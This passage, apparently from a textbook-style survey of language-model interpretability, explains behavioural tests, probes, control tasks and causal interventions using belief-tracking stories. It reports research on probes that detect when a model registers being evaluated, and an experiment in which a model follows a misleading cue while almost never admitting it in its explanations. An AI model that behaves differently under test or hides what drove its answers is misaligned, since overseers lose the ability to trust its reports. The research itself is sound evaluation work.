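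The version with the longer history made the more accurate predictions, so an evaluator who chose between the two by their scores on held-out orbits would choose the one whose activations carry the force less precisely. The ellipse is a real regularity and the better tool for this task, but that version's accuracy does not show that it computes forces. A system with a second heavy planet, whose pull bends the orbit away from an ellipse, might distinguish the two versions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

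### The same output for every input

Even a very wide test can fail to expose a difference in structure, as it would for the networks Kumar and colleagues compared. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a point and returning a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input in the range.

One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, then trained it until it drew effectively the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Testing the two networks on held-out points could not distinguish them.

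The two networks differ a great deal internally. In the bred network, a left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and later layers build on it, whereas no layer of the trained network is symmetric before the last. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but in the trained network it only distorts the picture. The trained network could have the same organisation spread across many neurons, which looking at single neurons would miss, so Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once. They found the same contrast.

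These networks are tiny, and whether a change was meaningful was judged by eye. Kumar and colleagues extend the point to language models by analogy, and their evidence is only suggestive. For instance, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes that error, but they note that its better answers do not show whether it has one procedure for adding or more separate ones. The skull example proves that two networks can agree on every input in a range and still work differently, but it does not show how often this happens in large models.

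Because of this difference, two models that give identical answers today may give different answers after a developer trains them further. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) took such pairs of networks and trained them back and forth 30 times on one part of the picture, for example to open and close the mouth. The bred networks kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained ones gradually spoiled it. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, both kinds spoiled the picture. Lehman and Stanley are two of Kumar's co-authors, so an independent test would be welcome. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions when a network's depth and connections fall within a narrow range.

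### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a human judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The judge would find its replies as sensible as a person's. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because it only looks up what its programmers wrote. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, and a system can give all the right answers without being intelligent.

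The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. A story of only 30 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, has 10³⁰ versions. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, holds about 10¹² bits, so it could store answers for only a minute fraction of them. If an evaluator draws stories at random from the whole range and the model gets 95% right, it must therefore be using something much more compact than a table. Block could accept this, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But the reply is strong for an evaluator, who wants to know what an actual model is doing.

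Testing on held-out stories works only if they come from the whole range of stories the capability applies to. Two hundred stories from 20 templates cover only a small part of that range, and a model could have memorised how to treat each template.

The reply also leaves open which compact rule the model uses. "Give the colour the vase had when Olga was last in the room" is as short as the rule about what she learned, and probably easier to compute, so compactness does not favour the belief rule. The model also does not need a single rule. Kumar and colleagues cite studies that found collections of narrow rules in models trained on Othello and arithmetic. Claude, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. Thousands of such rules take far less room than a table and can still cover a very wide range of cases.

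Two systems can even generalise in nearly the same way from different starting points. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, compared a program that searches explicit symbolic rules with a neural network trained to learn from few examples. Both had to learn 56 artificial languages, none of which had appeared in the network's earlier training. The network needed about as many examples as the symbolic program, while an ordinary network needed roughly ten times as many. Learning from so few examples is therefore poor evidence that a system has explicit symbolic rules.

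In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) proposes that a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can pass it. Taken literally, this means every finite test of answers fails, because Block's table could pass them all. A more useful version counts only rivals that a real model could plausibly implement. The evaluator then has to name those rivals and find inputs on which they would answer differently. The phone call is such an input for the two rules about Olga's vase. No input within the picture separates the two skull networks, so telling them apart requires looking inside them, changing them or training them further.

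## What does reading a variable from the activations show?

To look inside a language model, a researcher can start by training a probe, which reads a variable from the model's activations without changing them. Suppose the variable is the colour Anna believes the cup is. The researcher trains a linear probe as follows.

1. She writes 1,000 stories with two possible colours. Anna believes the cup is blue in half of them and red in the other half, and the cup's real colour varies independently of her belief.
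2. She runs the model on each story, followed by "Anna thinks the cup is", and records the activations at one layer for the last word. Each recording is a list h of numbers, often several thousand.
3. On 800 of the stories, she fits a rule that predicts Anna's believed colour from h.
4. She scores the rule on the other 200 stories, then repeats the procedure for other layers.

The usual rule is logistic regression,

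g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where g(h) is the estimated probability that Anna believes the cup is blue, w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to give the right labels as high a probability as possible. The score is either the accuracy or the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "blue" story above a randomly chosen "red" one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

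The cup's real colour has to vary independently of Anna's belief because a probe can also use shortcuts. If her belief were false in every story, she would believe the cup was blue exactly when it was red. A probe that read the real colour and reversed it would then score 100%.

A difference-of-means direction is simpler, because it requires no fitted weights. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations:

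v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two prompts in pair i, and n is 16. After rescaling v to length 1, they scored each new prompt x by the projection h(x)·v. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six open models they tested. This method leaves little room for memorisation, but v contains every consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs. Noël found that the score can also depend heavily on how the researcher words the pairs.

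A high score shows that a simple rule can recover the variable from the activations at that layer and word. It does not show that the model uses the variable, since a model could represent the colour Anna believes and still answer with the last colour in the story. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, a prompt's score poorly predicted whether the model's answer mentioned being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in all six models and, in four of them, no better than for random directions. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness, so there was little variation to predict.

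### Controls for what the probe itself contributes

Even the claim that the activations carry the variable needs some care. They may retain the words of the story so well that a flexible probe can work out Anna's belief for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the probes again. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

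selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the cup example, the researcher could assign each character's name a random colour. If her probe gets 92% of the real labels right and 61% of the random ones, its selectivity is 92 − 61 = 31 percentage points.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy.

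Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is less certain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but always has the same label in the control, so the control rewards memorisation in a way that the real task does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control comes only from the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results partly support this doubt, since selectivity was 5.4 points lower on ELMo's first layer than on its second, perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

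A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, and position cannot explain this difference.

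Text-only baselines show how much a classifier can predict without any activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict what kinds of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79.09% of the targeted labels right, while two text-only classifiers got about 62%. This is evidence that the activations make information available that those classifiers did not find in the text. The probes could still be relying on cues in the wording that the classifiers missed, a limit that *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges for similar controls.

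For the cup, the researcher can write stories that the simplest text-only baseline, a classifier that only counts words, cannot solve. In Steele and colleagues' visibility stories, Carol sees only one of the two painters. "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" and "Carol sees Ben but not Anna" contain the same words, so the classifier cannot determine what Carol believes.

A researcher can also compare the model with an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network's activations still depend on the words in the story, even though it has learned nothing about language. If a probe reads Carol's belief equally well from both networks, the researcher has no reason to credit the model's training for the probe's success. Hewitt and Liang consider this baseline complementary to control tasks, because it tests the network, while a control task tests the probe.

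### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT by deleting the information. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the activations, then removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did much better than always giving the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Removing any large part of the activations can harm its predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

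| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.34% | 31.76% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.53% | 86.09% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT's activations lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by fewer than five, so BERT probably uses that information to predict words. A probe could also read where phrases start, but deleting that information did no harm. The random comparison matters most for the grammatical relations between words. Deleting them reduced accuracy to 7.05%, but this removed 738 directions, and removing as many random ones reduced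 it to 12.31%.

The finding about phrases comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.46%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from context. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a later layer could still use the same property in another form.

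### Separating evaluation from format

Training data can undermine a probe even when the probe has learned something real about the activations. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real users' chat prompts. The two differ in context (evaluation or deployment) and in format, since benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates such as multiple choice.

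Devbunova varied context and format separately, giving four kinds of prompt. The structured evaluation prompts came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the conversational evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of these chats as benchmark questions while keeping the user's intent.

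She trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts of matched length, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. The results at other layers were similar.

| Probe | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | Dialogue openings (evaluation) | Chat prompts (deployment) | Chat prompts in benchmark format (deployment) |
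|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classification | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe behaved almost exactly like a format classifier. Formal wording does not explain its errors, because the probe classified almost none of the chat prompts as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but kept their structure. Some of the first benchmark-style rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake. After Devbunova removed those, the share of benchmark-style rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

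Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the concept of evaluation, but it may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. In its training data, every prompt from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual was labelled evaluation and every prompt derived from ShareGPT was labelled deployment. She tested the probe on a held-out fifth of the same data, so one that recognised the sources would have done just as well. The perfect score on MuTual makes dataset recognition more plausible, because an opening line of dialogue without its exercise contains little to show that it comes from a test.

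She also tried both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. These are test prompts from sources that neither probe had seen in training, but both probes classified all of them as deployment. One would expect this from a probe that recognises sources, but it isn't decisive, because a harmful request may look just like something a real user would write. A better test would hold out entire sources, for example by training on MuTual and testing on conversational items from another benchmark.

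The case against the standard probe is much stronger. The evidence comes from only one model, but any probe can use the same shortcut if format and context always go together in its training prompts.

### When the model succeeds and the probe fails

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, descriptions of small networks of states. Two actions, A and B, led along separate paths to different rewards, and the model had to name the better action. It got 60 of 60 right when the paths had two steps, and 48 of 60 when they had four.

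Sion tested whether a probe could read the second state on the path the model rejects from the activations just before the answer. The probe chose from six candidate states, and a matched pair of networks counted as right only if the probe was right for both. He fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance, and used only networks where the model had chosen correctly. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, while independent guesses would get about 2.8%. A classifier that used the model's choice and seven features of the text, but no activations, got 19.5%.

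The model may have chosen without representing that state, for instance by working backwards from the rewards. Or the probe may have failed to read a state that was there. Sion's later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states printed next to an action in the prompt. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed code for its label, whatever the surrounding text. Simpler probes read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy.

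When Sion instead represented the candidates by the activations at their labels in the prompt, the best probe got about 69% of pairs right. But this result was also hard to interpret, because there were only two states at the second step, and a probe that found the one on the chosen path could get the other by elimination. A control based on elimination scored 82%.

In a final experiment, Sion rebuilt the pairs so that elimination would not work. Two possible continuations of the rejected path swapped roles between the members of a pair, while the chosen path stayed the same. He also added positive controls, variables that the probe should be able to read if it works at all. The first control was to identify a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates. Accuracy rose from 39% with about 218 training examples to 75% with 852, and reached 89% after he added more, so the earlier failures on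 this control were at least partly due to a lack of training data.

With the controls passed, the probe identified the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time, but that of the rejected path only 52.1%, where chance was 50%. The near-chance result is stronger evidence that the variable is absent than the first failure was. If the variable is absent, the probe will almost always score near chance, so such a score multiplies the odds of absence by about 1/m, where m is the probability that the probe would miss the variable if it were present. The odds barely change if m is 90%, but quadruple if m is 25%.

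Nobody knows the true value of m here, and passing the controls does not guarantee that m is low for the rejected path. The model might carry that continuation at another word or in a form that the probe cannot read. The same probe reached 70.3% on the rejected path when the rules that differed within a pair came earlier in the prompt. Sion treats these later results as exploratory and does not conclude that the representation is absent.

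### Probes for characters' beliefs

The evidence on beliefs includes the opposite case, where a probe succeeds and the model fails. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. Each version of the story ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of probes to read whether the statement is true and another to read whether Noor would believe it. Each set had one probe for each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one.

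Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads were at chance for predicting whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Neither the statement nor the sentence about what Noor saw is enough to predict her belief. If the statement says "almond", she believes it only if she saw the swap, and if it says "oat", only if she did not. A linear probe cannot combine two separately encoded facts in this way, so the activations must already contain some combination of them. This result is therefore better evidence than reading a colour that the story states outright. The highest accuracies are probably somewhat inflated because they are the best of many probes, but luck alone would be unlikely to concentrate them in the middle layers.

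Yet the same model answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly, compared with 95% when the character's belief was true. It seems to have carried information about the character's belief without using it properly in its answers. However, the probes used a statement after each story, while the test used a question with two possible answers, so the model may not have formed the same internal state in both cases.

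How many of a model's heads carry a belief may depend on the material. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar probes on a model that processes video. Many of that model's heads carried the main character's belief, whereas only a small group did in Mistral. The paper suggests that the model can pass beliefs on to later layers more easily because the material is a simple two-dimensional grid world.

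Probe results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed models of various sizes and used control tasks to check the results. Probes read beliefs better from larger models and from models with further training, but changes to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning could make the probes less accurate. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024), found sensitivity even to prompt changes that should have helped.

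What a drop in accuracy means depends on how the researcher trained the probe. If she trained a separate probe for each prompt, the drop suggests that the model represents the belief less clearly under the new wording. If she trained a probe on one prompt and used it on another, the model may represent the belief just as clearly, but along a different direction in its activations.

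## What does changing the activations show?

A probe can read Anna's believed colour from activations that the model never uses to answer. To learn whether the model uses those activations, a researcher has to change them and see what happens to the answer. A change in the answer is weak evidence on its own, because disturbing a network almost anywhere will alter its output. The evidence is much stronger if the researcher correctly predicts which answer the model will switch to.

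Causal abstraction is a theory of how to make such predictions. The researcher writes her hypothesis as a small causal model, with a few variables and a rule for computing each from the others. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements this model if we can match the model's variables to parts of the network so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. A network may fail this condition even if it gives the same answers as the hypothesis on ordinary inputs.

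For the cup, the variables are the colour Anna believes it to be, its real colour, and which of these the question concerns. The rule for the answer is

answer = believed colour if the question is about belief, and real colour otherwise

### Swapping part of one run into another

To test this hypothesis, the researcher can carry out an interchange intervention.

1. She picks one variable and chooses where in the network it should be, for example in certain activations at the last word of the prompt in layer 14.
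2. She runs a base input: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. Anna thinks the cup is".
3. She runs a donor input: "Omar believes the hat is green. In reality the hat is white. The hat is". She records the activations at the chosen place.
4. She runs the base input again, puts the donor's activations in that place, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.
5. She compares the model's answer with the one her rule gives when the chosen variable takes its value from the donor.

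Without a swap, the right answers are blue for the base and white for the donor. The prediction after the swap depends on what the swapped activations encode.

| What the swapped activations hold | Predicted answer to the base input |
|---|---|
| The believed colour | green |
| The real colour | blue |
| Which colour the question concerns | red |
| The finished answer | white |

A red answer would be especially informative because red isn't the right answer to either input. The model would have combined the donor's question with the base story's colours. A blue answer would provide little evidence, since the answer would also stay blue if the swap did nothing. To test for the real colour, the researcher needs a base input that asks about the cup itself.

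Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–donor pairs on which the model's answer after the swap matches the answer the hypothesis predicts. The researcher has to compare it with the score of a swap that has no effect. If her hypothesis predicts a changed answer in half of the pairs, such a swap scores 50% in a model that answers correctly.

A network rarely represents a variable in a set of neurons used for nothing else. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both are mismatched. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that held the intermediate judgments, such as "the first pair matches", but they did find these judgments after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

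Distributed alignment search looks for such axes automatically. It swaps only the part of the activations that lies in a small subspace:

h′ = h(base) + P[h(donor) − h(base)]

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen place, and P keeps the component of the difference that lies in the subspace. The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace to minimise

L = −Σ log p(predicted answer after the swap)

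summed over a set of training pairs. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs. She needs them because the search itself aims to make the hypothesis come out true.

### How a model looks back for a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses interchange interventions to trace how models answer questions about beliefs. In its stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills his with beer, and then Carla fills hers with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds. The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

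The hypothesis is that the model labels each person, container and drink as first or second, by order of mention. Next to each drink, it stores the labels of that drink's person and container. When the question is about Carla and her container, the model copies their labels to the last word of the prompt and finds the drink stored with the same labels. It then uses the drink's own label, "second", to retrieve the word "coffee".

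Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label beside the stored information and another copy at a later word. An attention head connects the two copies and fetches the stored information.

To test the final lookback, they used a donor story in which Carla acts first and the drinks are new. The right answer for the donor story is tea, the first drink mentioned. They then swapped the activations at the last word. If those activations hold the drink itself, the answer to the base story should change from coffee to tea. If they hold the label "first", it should change to beer, the first drink in the base story.

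The model answered beer with a swap at any layer from 34 to 52, and tea with a swap after layer 56. It therefore seems to hold the label in the earlier layers and retrieve the drink between layers 52 and 56. Beer is not the right answer to either story, so the swap cannot simply have copied the donor's answer.

Another lookback handles what a character sees. By default, neither character knows what the other did, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character lacks the information. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he knows what is in her container. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which Bob can observe Carla into one in which he cannot, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in her container.

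| Where they swapped activations | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the answer prompt | after 31 |
| Both places | from 10 onwards |

Swapping the activations at either place alone was not enough between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues explain this gap by saying that each place holds one copy of a label, and that the model can't connect the two copies if only one is swapped, because they no longer match. A gradual transfer of information over those layers might leave a similar gap, so this is weaker evidence than the switch to beer. Stories with two characters also don't show exactly what the model fetches in this lookback. Prakash and colleagues think it fetches the label of the person whom the character observes.

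Little of this mechanism is specific to belief, since order labels would work equally well for a question about who poured which drink. In these stories, a character either knows what is in a container or does not, so nobody's belief conflicts with the facts. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs.

### One state for the colour and another for the question

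Steele and colleagues tested the conflict directly, with stories that state a believed colour and a different real one. They used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace that controls answers about belief. When they replaced the activations in this subspace with those from another story, the answer changed to that story's colour. They then tested the same subspace on questions about the real colour, and tested a subspace trained on real-colour questions on questions about belief.

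Steele and colleagues report the result as transfer, which is how much a subspace for one kind of question controls answers to the other kind, divided by how much it controls answers to its own. If a swap changes 90% of belief answers and 81% of reality answers to the donor's colour, and swapping a random subspace changes none, the transfer is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. If the subspace held a colour marked as Anna's belief, transfer to questions about the real cup should be low. It was between 0.87 and 0.95 in the three main models. Steele and colleagues conclude that the subspace is a general "value slot", which holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

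They found the distinction at the last word of the question, in subspaces they call routers. In one experiment, the base story says that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red. The prompt ends with "The cup is", which the model normally completes with "red". They swapped in the subspace from a donor story about somebody's belief that a different object is another colour, say green. The model should answer green if the subspace carries a colour, and blue if it carries the instruction to report what someone believes. The model gave the base story's believed colour every time. Swapping in a router for reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief.

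| Model | Value slot: transfer between belief and reality (96 held-out items) | Router: success on its own task (90 held-out items) | Router: largest effect on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The last column shows that the router for belief and the router for reality are largely separate. Before running the experiment on Mistral and OLMo-2, Steele and colleagues decided that an effect below 0.30 would count as separation.

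The model also seems to use the value slot for beliefs it has to infer. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stories that state a belief and another on stories where the model must infer it from what the character saw. On 72 held-out items per model, transfer between the two ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 in models without instruction training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for stated beliefs reached only 0.47 on inferred ones, while the subspace for inferred beliefs reached 0.89 on stated ones.

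These results refine the claim that the model represents Anna's belief. The value slot is not reserved for her belief, since changing it also changes answers about the cup. A researcher who intervened only there would conclude that the model does not separate belief from fact, although its answers separate them almost perfectly. But changing the router makes the model report the other colour from the same story, so the model must keep track of which colour goes with her belief and which with the cup.

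In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the clause about belief from those in the clause about reality. The router might use this information to find the right colour, much as the model uses a label to find a drink in Prakash and colleagues' account. Steele and colleagues consider this possible but say that testing it would require intervening on the attention heads.

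The evidence for the router is stronger than the evidence for the slot. A subspace that only made one colour word more likely would also shift both kinds of answer in the same way, even if it stored nothing about the story. The router results are harder to explain this way, because the model switched to a colour that did not appear in the donor.

Steele and colleagues also removed the routers during ordinary runs, without a donor. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for belief lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and the model tended to give the real colour instead. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. As another control, they swapped a belief router into questions that were already about belief. This should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. Steele and colleagues attribute the disruption to donor activations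 slightly outside the range that such questions normally produce.

Interventions also help show whether a state can be wrong, which many philosophers require of a representation. If a researcher changes the colour in the value slot from blue to red, the state is wrong about the story, in which Anna still believes the cup is blue, and it causes the model to answer red.

Geiger and colleagues point out a difficulty with errors that arise naturally. Suppose a network follows a simple rule except on one odd input. A more complicated rule that includes the exception would match the network perfectly, and under that rule the network makes no error. We can say the network misrepresents something only if we prefer the simpler rule, even though it fits slightly less well. That preference seems reasonable if the simpler rule also predicts new cases better.

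### A map that can fit almost any hypothesis

Distributed alignment search assumes that a variable lies in a linear subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped the assumption and let the researcher use any reversible function, however complicated, to translate activations into the variables of her hypothesis. They call this function an alignment map.

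They prove that a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy then exists for any network and any hypothesis that meet five conditions.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room to compute the hypothesis's variables in the right order.
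5. The network solves the task.

The conditions are fairly mild. They suffice, roughly, because every input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the base and donor inputs from them. The map can then compute the answer that the hypothesis predicts and output activations that later layers will turn into that answer, which means the map itself does the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

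Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested the hypothesis that a small, untrained network with random weights compares two pairs of inputs and then compares the results. With a neural network as the map, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested untrained language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The hypothesis was that the model registers the order in which the names recur and uses it to choose between them. The accuracy was nearly perfect, although the untrained models cannot do the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

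### What simple maps, new items and untrained predictions leave open

One response is to allow only simple maps, as Steele and colleagues did by using linear subspaces. In Sutter and colleagues' language experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. This is some reason to trust linear maps more. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task.

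Even a linear map can have many adjustable numbers. Choosing an 8-dimensional subspace among 4,000 activations involves 8 × (4,000 − 8), or about 32,000, of them. Models also may not store every variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, with the direction of the activations identifying each symbol and their size giving its position. They know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

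Held-out items also help, depending on what is new about them. Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps worked on new sentences that reused the training names, even in untrained models, but failed when the names were different. The held-out items in Steele and colleagues' experiments were new combinations from a small set of templates, names and colours, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on new vocabulary would be. Steele and colleagues' router, trained with "believes", did still work with "reckons" and "is convinced", but they tested this only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

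A better safeguard is to test predictions that the map wasn't trained to satisfy. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to control answers about belief, and it also controlled answers about reality. There is no particular reason to expect this from a map that had only learned to produce the desired belief answers. The separation between the two routers is similar evidence. Another hypothesis could still make the same predictions. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that several different algorithms can match the same network.

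Some interventions need no trained map. Prakash and colleagues switched the model's answer from coffee to beer by swapping every activation at the last word, so the theorem about flexible maps does not apply to that result. But the swap also moves everything else the model carries at that word, so it shows in which layers the order label matters without isolating the label. They therefore also searched for a smaller subspace. Swapping only that subspace gave the same answers, but finding it required training, which reintroduced some of the flexibility.

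### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Even with a simple map and held-out items, an intervention may work for reasons unrelated to the variable. To test for this, researchers use a specificity control, which is an intervention built in the same way that doesn't target the variable being tested. The evidence for the variable is how much larger the real intervention's effect is than the control's.

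*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why the choice of control matters. In its experiments, models answer a multiple-choice question after reading the misleading cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)," where X is always wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue raised the rate of choosing X by 63.8 percentage points. When asked to explain the choice, the model mentioned the cue in only 0.43% of cases. The explanation might still depend on the cue, so Eftekharizadeh looked for that dependence in the activations.

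For each pair of options, he found a direction in the activations that distinguished a cue naming one option from a cue naming the other. These directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variance in held-out activations. He then removed the activations' component along the direction and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed at the start of the explanation. On his scale, 1 is the change caused by changing the cue itself to name another wrong option.

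The effect in Llama-3.2-3B was small, at 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), but it was reliably larger than the effect of random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations. A researcher who used only that control could have reported that the explanation specifically depends on the cue.

Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the cue labels and fitted new directions by the same procedure. Erasing these reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The remaining 0.0007 to 0.0011, which might be specific to the cue, is about 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue. The result failed the criterion he had set beforehand, which required the control's share to be reliably below 50%. The control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares. But the size of the edits does not explain the failure, since erasing the real and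 scrambled directions removed similar amounts of activation.

The same problem can arise when a researcher copies whole components from one run to another. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 when both runs had the same cue and by 0.189 when the cues differed. Almost any activations from an answering run would apparently have had that effect, so the change is not evidence that the copied activations carried the cue.

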